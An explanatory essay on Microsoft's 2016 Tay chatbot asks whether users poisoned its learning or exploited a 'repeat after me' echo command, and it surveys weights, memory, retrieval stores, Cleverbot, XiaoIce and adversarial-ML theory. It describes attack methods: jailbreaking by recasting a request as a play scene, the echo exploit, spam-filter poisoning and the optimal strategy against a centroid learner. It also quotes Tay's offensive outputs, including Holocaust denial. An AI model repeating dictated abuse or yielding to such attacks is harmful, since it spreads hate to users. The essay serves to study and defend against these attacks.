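# Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and how AI systems that learn from users differ from models with frozen weights

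## How a chatbot can change after release

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Within hours it was repeating what users said, and it then began producing racially charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft withdrew it in under a day. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company's head of research had apologised by Friday.

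Tay's users could have changed it, or they could have found inputs that would have made it post abuse anyway. The usual account is that they changed it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls Tay the first real-world poisoning attack and attributes it to the bot updating itself as it talked. But screenshots of abusive posts can't show which explanation is right, because a bot that has learned nothing from its users may also post abuse when it first meets the kind of input on which it fails. The difference affects how to interpret any tests run before release. If users altered the system, the tests described a version that no longer exists; if they didn't, the tests were right about the inputs they contained but lacked the ones that led to abuse.

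### What weights are, and why a chat leaves them alone

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the models behind current chatbots consist of large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses those numbers. The weights determine how the model responds to an input.

Training sets a model's weights. OpenAI's example is the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guess at the next word is close to random. The training program compares the guess with the actual next word in the text, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. In symbols, new weights = old weights − η × g, where g is the slope of the error with respect to the weights and η is a small number that sets the step size. After a very large number of these steps, the model assigns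 high probabilities to "right", "around" and "back", and a low probability to "teapot".

Answering a user is a different computation from training. The program runs the text of the conversation through the weights to get a probability for each possible next word, picks a word, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability is P(next word | context, weights), where the context is all the text the model receives for that reply, including the conversation so far. This calculation doesn't change the weights. To change them, somebody has to run the training step as well and save the result.

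Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes a language model as a stateless function, which takes in text, returns a continuation and is unchanged afterwards. He quotes an Anthropic engineer who said that Claude 3, a 2024 model, ran on tens of thousands of identical servers, each of which loaded the same static file, and that the file never changed.

A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation even when its weights are frozen. It will use a name the user gave ten lines earlier, for example, because the product sends the earlier conversation back in with every new message. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into chats in the hope of training a better bot, which he calls a waste of time. Replies also vary by chance. OpenAI notes that the same question can get different answers on different occasions because several continuations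 are plausible. One odd reply is therefore poor evidence that the model itself has changed.

### Online learning, periodic retraining and frozen weights

Whether users' words affect a chatbot's weights depends on how the developer runs the model after release. Google's *Production ML systems*, a lesson for engineers, distinguishes static training, in which a team trains a model once and serves that same model for a while, from dynamic or online training, in which the team trains continuously or at least frequently. Continuous training leaves a developer much less time to notice a problem than frequent training does.

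Online learning, in the strict sense, means updating a model continually from data that arrives while it is in use. One user's message can affect the reply another user gets a minute later, before any employee reviews it. Under periodic retraining, the developer collects data for weeks or months, selects from it, trains a new version and releases it. Users' messages can still influence the weights, but only after this delay and any filtering the developer applies. Frozen-weight deployment means serving a model whose weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

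The last two overlap, since a periodically retrained model is frozen between releases. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but it does not use chats from business and education workspaces by default. A conversation therefore doesn't change the current model, but it may influence a later one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much. Willison doubted that companies add every chat to the next training run, but he also called them notoriously secretive.

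According to Google, a static model is simpler to run but goes out of date when the patterns in the data change. Dynamic training keeps up with those changes but requires more resources and closer monitoring. Google advises engineers to monitor the incoming data in both cases.

A chatbot with frozen weights can still change after release. Its replies also depend on information kept outside the weights, which may be called stored state. Examples include a database of past conversations, a user's saved memory and the developer's standing instructions. If an engineer rewrites those instructions, every user gets a somewhat different bot running on the same weights.

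### Where a user's words can leave a trace

Leaving aside the developer's own edits, a user's message can persist in four places, which differ a good deal in how far the effect spreads and how hard it is to reverse.

| Place | Whom it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Everyone who uses that version | Until the developer replaces the version, and longer if the next one builds on it or reuses the data | Return to an earlier version, retrain without the data, or attempt to remove its influence |
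| A store shared by all users | Anyone whose message calls up the entry | Until someone deletes the entry or filters it out | Delete or block the entry |
| One user's memory | That user | Until the user deletes it or the product revises it | Delete the memory and the chats or files behind it |
| The context of one conversation | Whoever is in that conversation | Until the conversation ends or outgrows the length the model can take in | Start a new conversation |

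The weights are the hardest part to clean, because each training example shifts a great many of them slightly and an unwanted sentence isn't stored in any one place. A model can still reproduce text from its training, and Vassilev and colleagues list training data extraction, in which an attacker uses prompts to obtain that text, among the known attacks. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of their training text, which is a fair account of the mechanism but can mislead readers about how the models behave. Vassilev and colleagues also describe machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training examples. The efficient versions are approximate, and they exist because retraining from scratch is expensive.

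A chatbot can change through a shared knowledge base. In retrieval-augmented generation, now a common design, the system searches the knowledge base for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. The developer can then change what the model appears to know without retraining it. Users can change it too, but only if something they write gets into the knowledge base.

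ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about a user in that user's account. As Willison described it in 2024, the bot records a short note, such as a name or a preference, and the product silently adds the note to the context of later chats. According to OpenAI's page, the feature can now also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, so the user has to delete both, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Saved memories stay until the user removes them, but OpenAI warns that details drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember. A person's experience of the product may therefore shift over some months without new weights or an attack. Willison's rule that every new chat starts from a clean slate still holds for the model itself, but it holds for the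 product only when the user has switched personalisation off.

Information can also move between the four places. When a personal account has the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models, so words in one user's memory could influence the weights of a later version.

One product can use all four. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes the design of social chatbots like XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion bot in China. A neural network generates candidate replies from its weights. Other candidates come from a shared index of messages and responses, which the developers collected from conversations between people, for instance on social networks. A profile of each user's age, interests and current mood helps rank the candidates. The current session supplies the context. XiaoIce was Tay's predecessor, but the paper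 describes a general design and was published two years after Tay, so it doesn't prove how Tay worked. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's claims that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. The tailoring sounds like a memory for each user. "Smarter" could refer to new weights or a growing shared store, or it could just be marketing.

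### Cleverbot: learning without changing weights

A chatbot can learn a lot from a shared store of user conversations, even if nothing else in the system changes. One example is Cleverbot, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter first put online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), published by Existor, the company behind Cleverbot, explains the method by starting with an empty database. The first user types "hello". The program saves this as something people say at the start of a conversation and, having no other line, replies "hello". The user then types "how are you?", which the program saves as something people say after "hello". Now it has two possible replies. It continues in the same way, saving each thing the user says along with what came before, then finding the past conversation that best matches the present one and reusing a line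 from it.

In Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, Carpenter called the result a "conversational Wikipedia". MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) had described much the same arrangement when his program won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots.

Cleverbot has no training step. A fixed algorithm compares lines of text with other lines of text, and only the collection of lines grows. Yet the system does learn in the everyday sense. Cleverbot could not handle every alphabet properly until late 2014. After that, it saved what Greek speakers typed, and Existor reports that it picked up Greek almost from scratch, reaching nearly 40,000 database rows by October 2015.

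Existor also knew that people type things a company would rather not repeat. It had kept about 1.4 billion of the 7 or 8 billion interactions since 1996, and Cleverbot used only 279 million of those to form its replies. Much of that gap came from the cost of storage and searching, but some of it was deliberate. Filtering rules favoured longer, less repetitive conversations and largely banned swearing and explicit sexual references, mostly by matching lines against lists that staff had compiled by hand. The lists were more complete for English than for most other languages, so a Polish or Turkish user might well have run into gaps in the filter. Existor published this account in January 2016, two months before Tay.

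If Cleverbot insults a visitor, another user may have recently added the insult to its stored replies. The insult may also have been stored for years, with this visitor's conversation the first to match it, in which case Cleverbot has not changed. Existor could tell which happened if it recorded when each reply was added, and it could then delete the insult. By 2015 the company had also begun to train a neural network on the Cleverbot logs to generate replies word by word. Any insult that network learned from the logs would be spread across its weights, where an engineer could not look it up.

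### Drift, poisoning, probing and jailbreaks

Drift is a change over time in how often a released system behaves in a given way, whatever the cause. For example, a tax-help bot that nobody has modified might answer 19 out of 20 questions correctly in March but only 15 out of 20 by May, because the tax rules changed in April. New weights, edited instructions, more information in the bot's memory or a different group of users could each produce the same decline.

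Poisoning means supplying data that a system will learn from or store, in order to change its later behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on Gmail's spam filter, which Google updated continuously on new mail. At about the time of Tay, attackers sent millions of messages to try to skew the filter so that other malicious messages could get through. Their glossary defines poisoning as an attack at a model's training stage. The wider definition used here also covers an insult that someone plants in Cleverbot's database, even though no training happens there. Both definitions require intent, so a Cleverbot user who swears out of habit changes the database without poisoning it.

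Probing means trying inputs on an unchanging system to find ones that make it fail. A player in an online game is probing when he tries one misspelling after another until the chat filter lets a swear word through. The filter has not changed, but once the player tells his friends what worked, the swear word will appear in the chat far more often. Probing can thus cause drift in a system that nobody has altered, so a rising rate of bad behaviour is not enough to show that a system has learned anything.

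A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a homework chatbot might refuse to write a pupil's essay, then write it when he recasts the request as a scene in a play. (Vassilev and colleagues define the term by its aim, so they count failed attempts too.) The effect is limited to that conversation. The chatbot will still refuse a classmate who asks plainly, and it will refuse the same pupil in a new chat unless something from the first conversation went into his saved memory. People find jailbreaks by probing the model, which also turns up other failures, including replies that no developer trained it to refuse.

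## What happened to Tay, and whether it learned

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay posted its first tweet, "hellooooooo world!!!", on the morning of 23 March 2016. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes a bot that had the manner of an American woman aged 18 to 24, told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games and commented on selfies. Microsoft had trained it partly on banter from a few improvisational comedians. People could also talk to it on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe.

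At 11 a.m. someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan with a reputation for pranks and offensive language. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, later read the threads and found that the board's users had goaded Tay more or less at random for nearly six hours, with no sign that they knew how it worked. Then, at about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user accidentally discovered an undocumented command. If someone told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever that person sent next. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan.

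Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts, one of which called for genocide, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). It took the bot offline about 16 hours after the release. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) put Tay's output at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy give roughly 93,000 for the end of April, and the deletions may explain the difference.

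Microsoft apologised on 25 March. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. The bot posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and told people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Each of these posts mentioned Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took the bot down again.

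In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which remained on social networks until 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft designed Zo to shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious topics. If a user kept pressing, Zo would leave with a line such as "im better than u bye". Blocking a topic prevents bad replies whatever their cause, so we can't infer from Zo's design what Microsoft thought had gone wrong with Tay.

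### What Microsoft said about learning

Microsoft's launch-day promise that Tay would get smarter with use was mainly about learning to talk to a particular person. Snopes (2016) quoted the official site, which gave the purpose as an experience "more personalized for you". One of the developers also told BuzzFeed on launch day about how Tay "can speak to you" more appropriately, a remark Walker (2016) quoted in the magazine *Reason*. This personalisation could make Tay nastier to someone who had been nasty to it, but it couldn't affect what Tay told a stranger.

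Microsoft may also have meant that its own staff would learn from the conversations. In *Repeat After Me*, Ottenheimer (2016) quotes a launch-day news story in which a company spokeswoman said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products". Microsoft could do that months later without changing the bot on Twitter.

Microsoft gave three accounts of the abuse in two days. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported the first on Thursday morning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" and get it to respond in inappropriate ways. The first statement attributes the abuse to learning, while the second could describe users who had found which messages would produce such responses from a bot that never changed.

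The third came on Friday from Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't specify what the company had overlooked, as The Washington Post noted, but he wrote that his team was working on "the specific vulnerability", which suggests that they had one particular fault in mind. A forgotten command fits that description better than a general tendency to absorb what users typed, though an engineer might also use "vulnerability" for a missing filter on the data that Tay learned from.

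Lee also wrote that Microsoft had expected the AI to "get better and better" through increased interaction. He gave no timetable, so his statement could describe either a bot that updated itself every minute or one that engineers retrained every few months.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are three main explanations for Tay's behavior. It may have had a command that made it repeat users' words, and learned nothing. It may have saved users' phrases in a shared store and reused them with other people. Or it may have updated its weights as it talked. One way to see how these explanations differ is to imagine a user who isn't trying to provoke Tay and sends it the same harmless question in hour 1 and hour 15.

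| Explanation | The innocent user's replies | What Microsoft's records would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Echo command | The same mix of replies in both hours | A repeat request just before each abusive post |
| Growing store of users' phrases | Worse in hour 15, but mainly for questions that resemble a conversation in which someone planted abuse | An earlier message from a user with the same or nearly the same wording |
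| Updated weights | Worse in hour 15 across a range of related questions, sometimes in words that no user had typed | Copies of the model from different hours that respond differently to the same question |

A test of whether Tay learned would need many copies of the same question, because its replies also varied by chance. The copies would have to come from fresh accounts so that earlier conversations with the same person couldn't affect the result. No such set of replies is public. The surviving record is mostly posts that people found shocking enough to save, along with the conversations that led to some of them.

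The rise in abuse over the day can't replace the missing test, because abuse could have risen even if Tay hadn't changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tay always obeys requests to repeat something offensive and replies offensively to one in 1,000 of all other messages. If one message in 1,000 is such a request in the morning, about 0.2% of Tay's posts will be offensive. If the trick spreads and one message in ten becomes such a request, the figure rises fiftyfold, to about 10%.

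The explanations are also compatible. If Tay saved its own posts as material for later replies, a user could have used the echo command to add a sentence to that material. Evidence that people dictated abuse to Tay therefore does not by itself show that Tay learned nothing. We would also need to know whether Tay ever repeated the dictated words in a conversation with somebody else.

### The case for an echo command

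Thomas argued within days of the shutdown that the command was the main cause of the worst posts. The timing supports this. By his account, 4chan's users had attacked Tay for most of the day with little lasting effect, and the serious damage began after someone found the command. A bot that quickly learned from what people typed should have got worse during those first six hours, but one that learned after a delay might not have, so the timing is evidence only against fast learning.

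His first version of the argument still involved learning. He wrote that Tay added the dictated text to its language system, where it could reuse and remix the phrases, and that the trolls reinforced them by talking to Tay in the same language. Later that day he added a note saying he now thought this was wrong. He had looked for cases where Tay reused dictated text and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text once, right after the command, and people then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

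His search addressed the central question, because a growing store could harm other people only through this kind of reuse. But it was a quick search by one person with no access to Tay's code. Microsoft was also deleting the most offensive posts, where reuse would have been easiest to spot. He found no reuse, which makes large-scale reuse less likely but doesn't rule out a small amount.

Thomas also thought the command was too much like an order for a conversational system to have picked up by itself. He guessed that engineers had written it for their own use and forgotten to remove it. The argument was stronger in 2016 than it would be now, because a current language model will repeat a sentence on request without any special rule. Ottenheimer's account of the exchange still gives it some support, because Tay's behavior looks scripted. Tay first acknowledged the command with a stock promise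 to do its best to copy and paste, and then posted the user's next message word for word.

In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun*, Thomas (2016) reports that a reader told him chatroom bots in the late 1990s had similar commands. Those bots used AIML, a language for writing rules that pair an expected message with a fixed reply. Thomas looked at ALICE, a free chatbot that runs on such rules, and found a rule that returns whatever text follows "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE or a similar library.

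The inference is weak, as his own test of ALICE shows. The public version answered "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, with only three dots. A modified version had a rule for the phrase, but it replied by suggesting a proper conversation instead of word games. So older chatbots did have echo rules, but a Microsoft engineer could easily have written another one, and nothing in the ALICE files ties Tay to that software.

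An anonymous commenter under Thomas's earlier post claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research and called it a search engine that had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has confirmed who this was. If the description is right, Tay is more likely to have relied on stored phrases than on updated weights, but that doesn't settle whether it was adding users' phrases to the store that day.

Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, had pointed out the command before Thomas did and came to the same conclusion. He claims to have analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that dictation "almost always" caused the offensive ones. He explains that attackers took screenshots of only the last step, so Tay seemed to have come up with the words. He advised asking for the whole thread whenever someone presented an objectionable tweet.

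Ottenheimer, however, doesn't count how many posts were dictated and how many weren't, and he describes the sample he made public as small and non-random. He says The Verge, whose reporter had searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, reached the same conclusion, but The Verge made a milder claim. It attributed many of the nastiest tweets to copying and said some of the weirder ones had come out unprompted. Ottenheimer's and Thomas's accounts are also not independent, because Thomas credited Ottenheimer with the discovery and Ottenheimer presents Thomas's posts as scientific proof.

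Even reporters who thought Tay had learned from its users agreed that the command produced many of the worst tweets, so the disagreement is about the rest.

### Offensive replies that nobody dictated

In the best-known exception, a Twitter user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and accepted that no repeat command had come before the reply. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts another exception. When asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay replied "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji.

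An echo command can't explain either reply. Learning from users could explain both, because 4chan users had spent the day sending Tay antisemitic messages. But Tay might also have produced both replies without learning anything after its release, if the material it started with was bad enough.

Thomas thought the Gervais sentence was fairly typical of a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. He suggested that if someone had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. On this view, Tay combined a sentence pattern with loose associations without checking whether the result was true. People had argued online about Hitler and atheism long before 2016, so the association needn't have come from anyone who talked to Tay.

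Tay could have answered that the Holocaust "was made up" without having read any Holocaust denial. "It was made up" is a common reply when someone asks whether an event happened, so a program that matches the form of a question to a common form of answer will sometimes deny a real atrocity. New America similarly discusses the answer as the output of a system that finds patterns in its training data without understanding them as a human would. According to Fortune, Microsoft had trained Tay's language on anonymised public data. A large sample of public posts would probably include both the stock reply and actual Holocaust denial.

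Tay also posted so much that a few such replies would be unsurprising. If a fault in the original data affected one reply in 1,000, a bot that posted 96,000 times in a day would produce about 96 bad replies. Because people were taking screenshots of offensive posts, most of those 96 would be widely seen, while the ordinary posts would not. We would expect a few unprompted offensive replies from an unchanged bot with a low failure rate, and also from a bot that had begun to learn from trolls.

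Neff and Nagy report that users also got Tay to make inappropriate comments about Hitler by sending it pictures. Its Chinese predecessor, XiaoIce, used the same ability to comment on photos of users' dogs and meals. A program that makes cheerful comments about photographs will also make them about a photograph of a dictator unless someone blocks it.

Some evidence suggests that Tay's replies changed during the day, but Microsoft is as likely a cause as the trolls. The Washington Post followed Tay's remarks on Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world. After users made a sustained effort to win Tay over to the campaign, it tweeted "i think i do" to one of them. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with one of a few almost identical replies, saying that Gamergate was bad and all genders were equal. The newspaper suspected that Tay's staff had stepped in.

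If so, the clearest change on record was an edit by the developer. Thomas instead read the same replies as the result of a rule against trolls that overrode the rest of the system. Tay did have stock answers on other sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. If the Gamergate rule was among them from the start, Tay may have given the earlier reply to a message that didn't trigger it, in which case nothing had changed.

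Tay also tweeted two quite different opinions about Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete who had recently come out as a transgender woman. The Washington Post suggested that users had confused Tay by trying to make it say certain things. But a bot that assembles its replies from many people's words has no settled opinion, so it may well contradict itself even in its first hour.

To find out whether Tay learned its answers about Gervais and the Holocaust from users or got them from bad source data, someone would have to ask the same questions of the version Microsoft launched that morning. If that version sometimes gave the same answers, the trolls had taught Tay nothing on those subjects.

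### What XiaoIce suggests about Tay's design

Neff and Nagy write that Microsoft based Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot about which more is public. By their account, both bots could store conversations, search them for the usual ways of responding to a remark, and use these to rank possible answers. XiaoIce's developers claimed that the situations it knew covered 51% of common human conversations, and the head of the development team wrote that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". Given what is public about XiaoIce, Tay most likely learned by adding to its stored conversations, if it learned from its users at all.

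XiaoIce's engineers reported in 2018 that it now retrieved 70% of its replies from its own past conversations, so one user's words could reach another, as they do in Cleverbot. If Tay worked this way and added new conversations quickly, a troll's phrase from the afternoon could have appeared in a stranger's conversation that evening.

The XiaoIce figure can't prove that this happened, because it describes a bot that had been collecting conversations for four years. Tay had none of its own when it launched, so its early replies must have come from material Microsoft had gathered beforehand. By the evening it had perhaps 100,000 exchanges of its own, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how large the initial collection was. A few new entries could still have affected Tay's replies on unusual topics, where there were few older ones, but they would probably have had little effect on common topics.

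The schedule for adding conversations to the store matters even more. A developer can add them every minute, or wait until staff have filtered a week's worth. Tay could have repeated users' phrases to other people on the same day only if conversations were added without that wait. XiaoIce's 70% figure and the phrase "self-learning" are compatible with either schedule. Neff and Nagy state that they did not set out to show Tay's inner workings or to explain why it became antisocial.

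XiaoIce has also been compared with Tay. It had been running since 2014 without a comparable scandal, and Microsoft said some 40 million people were using it by March 2016. Santa Clara University noted that press reports at the time called it "nicer" or "kinder" than Tay. Neff and Nagy treat the bots as functionally similar code that behaved well as XiaoIce on Chinese social networks and badly as Tay on Twitter. They conclude that a bot's behaviour depends on its users and setting as well as its design.

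If Tay's code really was similar to XiaoIce's, learning from users can't have been enough to ruin Tay, because XiaoIce learned from far more people for far longer. Hostile users would have to be part of the explanation. But they are also part of it if Tay was just repeating what users told it to say, since a repeat command is harmless until someone dictates something vile. The comparison is loose anyway, because the two bots differed in language, audience and platform, and XiaoIce may never have had a repeat command.

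### How Tay became the standard case of poisoning

By 2019, the story that Tay had learned from trolls was appearing without the doubts Thomas and others had raised. IEEE Spectrum described the repeat command correctly, then added that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. It gave the Gervais reply as its example.

Security researchers were meanwhile looking for real incidents to include in their lists of attacks on AI systems. Practitioners widely use one such catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. PromptRiskDB, another catalogue, reproduces its entry on Tay. According to the entry, attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset towards racist and offensive language. Tay's algorithms then "began to learn to generate reprehensible material", and Tay repeated it unprompted to innocent users.

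This closely matches the account that Thomas published and withdrew on the same day in 2016. The entry classifies the repeat command as persistence, MITRE's term for ways of keeping a foothold in a system, often by leaving behind poisoned training data or an altered model. An echo that ends with a single tweet leaves neither behind. The classification is therefore right only if Tay drew on the dictated words later, and public evidence on whether it did is lacking.

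The entry's wording is also close to IEEE Spectrum's. In both, Tay internalises the trolls' language and then repeats it unprompted to an innocent user. One may well derive from the other. If so, the only support for the claim is the Gervais reply, which an unaltered Tay could have given. MITRE's staff may have known more than they published, but the entry cites only public sources.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also classifies Tay as a case of poisoning, as does some teaching material. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, part of an online textbook, uses Tay as its first example and says that malicious users manipulated the chatbot's learning process. A memorandum on data poisoning from the Israeli institute INSS (2026) lists Tay first among four prominent real-world cases, though one of the other three is a research study on warfarin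 doses. Compilers probably keep including Tay because it is famous and few attacks have been confirmed.

The number of sources that call Tay a poisoning case is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* collects 28 reports, most of them by journalists working from the same tweets and the same Microsoft statements. The database's own classification is more cautious, or at least less specific. It lists all three types of failure in its scheme: specification, robustness and assurance. Robustness covers unsafe operation caused by changes in a system's environment or inputs, so a bot that received a new kind of message would qualify whether or not the message altered the bot.

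If Tay only repeated what users sent, it retained nothing from the attackers, and the attack was a very simple case of probing.

### What one uncontrolled case can establish

The Tay incident proved that a large company could test a chatbot before releasing it and still have it post calls for genocide within a day. Microsoft had run user studies with diverse groups, built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Nobody on either side of the argument over whether Tay learned disputes this.

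It is hard to tell what caused the change in Tay's replies, because several things changed at once. The users in the first hour were mostly curious people, but by late afternoon many were trolls who had read the same instructions. Microsoft's staff may also have been editing replies. Any learning would have added to the effects of both. Comparing Tay with a second copy, frozen at launch and given the same messages that evening, could have shown whether anything besides the users affected its replies. As far as anyone outside the company knows, no such copy was running.

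The surviving posts are also unrepresentative. Users saved the ones that shocked them, often without the messages that came before, and Microsoft removed many of the worst from public view. Neff and Nagy analysed 1,000 tweets, but these were other people's comments about Tay, collected to study how the public saw the bot. There is no published figure for how often Tay abused people who had done nothing to provoke it, even for a single hour of the day.

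Public evidence best supports the echo command as the explanation for a large share of the worst posts. Tay may also have reused phrases from a growing store, and XiaoIce's design gives some reason to think so, but nobody has produced a clear example. The evidence that Tay's weights were updated is even weaker, consisting of general talk of learning and unprompted replies that have simpler explanations.

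Microsoft could probably have determined in 2016 whether Tay learned from users, and could still do so if it kept the records. Dated entries in a database of stored text would show whether Tay saved any of the trolls' sentences and reused them. Copies saved at different times would show whether the weights had changed. A copy of the system from the morning of launch would be even more useful, because engineers could ask it the Gervais question a few thousand times and count how often it gave each answer.

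Other cases from the same period show the value of records. NDTV recalled a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a bot. That bot did learn from earlier conversations, and it went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Thomas, who never denied that persistent trolling could corrupt a chatbot, pointed to a hobbyist whose bot became casually racist a day or two after he switched it on. The hobbyist used his logs to trace its new hostility towards Asians to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and some months later it was much less racist, though it still occasionally said something offensive.

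## What theory says about attacking a learner and attacking a fixed model

The hobbyist's bot learned its hostility from a user, while Tay's echo command existed before anyone found it. Security researchers had named both kinds of attack ten years before Tay, because spammers were already using them against mail filters.

### Causative and exploratory attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes causative attacks, which alter the training process through influence over the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and try to discover something about the trained system, for instance by probing it. The paper's running example is a program that watches a computer network and flags intrusions. A causative attacker teaches the program that his kind of break-in is normal traffic, while an exploratory attacker looks for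 a break-in that the program already misses.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, apply the distinction to a spam filter that retrains periodically on incoming mail. Before a campaign, a spammer can send harmless messages that use the same words as the planned spam, so that the filter learns to associate those words with ordinary mail. This fails if the filter doesn't retrain before the campaign starts. The spammer can instead reword the spam until some version gets through, which works just as well against a filter that never retrains.

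Researchers now more often call the two kinds of attack poisoning and evasion, according to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017). The term "exploratory" covers slightly more than probing, since an attacker who knows enough about the algorithm and its training data may not need to query the model to find an input that makes it fail.

The 2010 paper also describes the attacks as two games. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses the inputs that the trained system will face. In the causative game, the attacker still chooses those inputs but can also influence the training data. For example, someone who has taught a bot an insult will still want to ask it questions that bring the insult out. Evidence that Tay's users chose their messages cleverly therefore fits both kinds of attack.

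Many learning methods assume that the inputs a system receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. A developer who relies on testing before release similarly assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Attackers can break the first assumption by changing either the training data or the inputs in use. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that online learning may make causative attacks, which influence the training data, easier. The system's behaviour is supposed to change as it runs, so gradual manipulation may be hard to distinguish from a legitimate trend.

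### Splitting a rise in failures into two parts

A simple sum separates the effects of the two attacks. Let x be what a user sends, D(x) the share of all traffic that consists of x, and r(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The system here includes both the weights and any stored state, and a failure is any reply the developer would not want. The overall failure rate is then

F = Σ D(x) r(x)

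where Σ means adding up over all inputs. If both the traffic and the system change between two dates, the change in F is

Σ D_old(x) [r_new(x) − r_old(x)] + Σ [D_new(x) − D_old(x)] r_new(x)

The first sum measures the effect of the change in the system, using the old traffic. The second measures the effect of the change in the inputs, using the new system. If nobody has altered the weights or the stored state, the first sum is zero, however bad the replies have become. An exploratory attack affects only the second sum. Barreno and colleagues describe its aim as "concentrating probability mass on high-cost instances", which in this notation means raising D(x) where r(x) is already high.

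The split is exact, but it depends on which change we count first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot fails only on baiting messages. In the morning these make up 1% of its traffic and succeed 10% of the time, so it fails on 0.1% of all messages. By evening they make up 20% and succeed 50% of the time, so it fails on 10%. Under the formula, the system accounts for 0.4 of the 9.9-percentage-point increase (1% of traffic times a 40-point rise in the success rate) and the inputs for 9.5. If we instead measure the system's change on the evening traffic and the inputs' change on the morning system, the system accounts for 8 points and the inputs for 1.9.

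Both calculations are right, but they measure different things. The first gives how much worse the evening's bot would have handled the morning's messages, and that difference is small. A replay test estimates the same quantity if its fixed inputs resemble the old traffic. The second gives how much abuse Microsoft would have prevented by freezing the bot in the morning. Of the 9.9 points, 7.6 exist only because the bot got worse at handling baiting and baiting also became more common, so there may be no single correct way to divide the total between the trolls' messages and the bot's learning.

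The innocent user who asks the same question in hour 1 and hour 15 has the same D(x) both times, so her second sum is zero, and any rise beyond chance must come from a change in the system.

### How many hostile messages move a learner

How easily attackers can change a learner depends a lot on how it treats old data. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analyzed this for a very simple learner that several intrusion detection systems had used. It keeps an average of the data it has accepted, and it accepts a new point only if that point lies within a distance R of the average. A simple chatbot of this kind might, for example, score each message for rudeness, treat the average score as normal, and learn nothing from a message whose score is more than R away from that average.

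Trolls who want to make this bot ruder should send messages exactly R ruder than its current average, because the bot would ignore anything worse and milder messages would move the average less. As the average rises, they can send ruder messages. Kloft and Laskov proved that this is the best strategy against this kind of learner, assuming the attackers know the algorithm and its current state. That assumption favors the attackers, but security engineers make it deliberately so that their defenses don't rely on secrecy.

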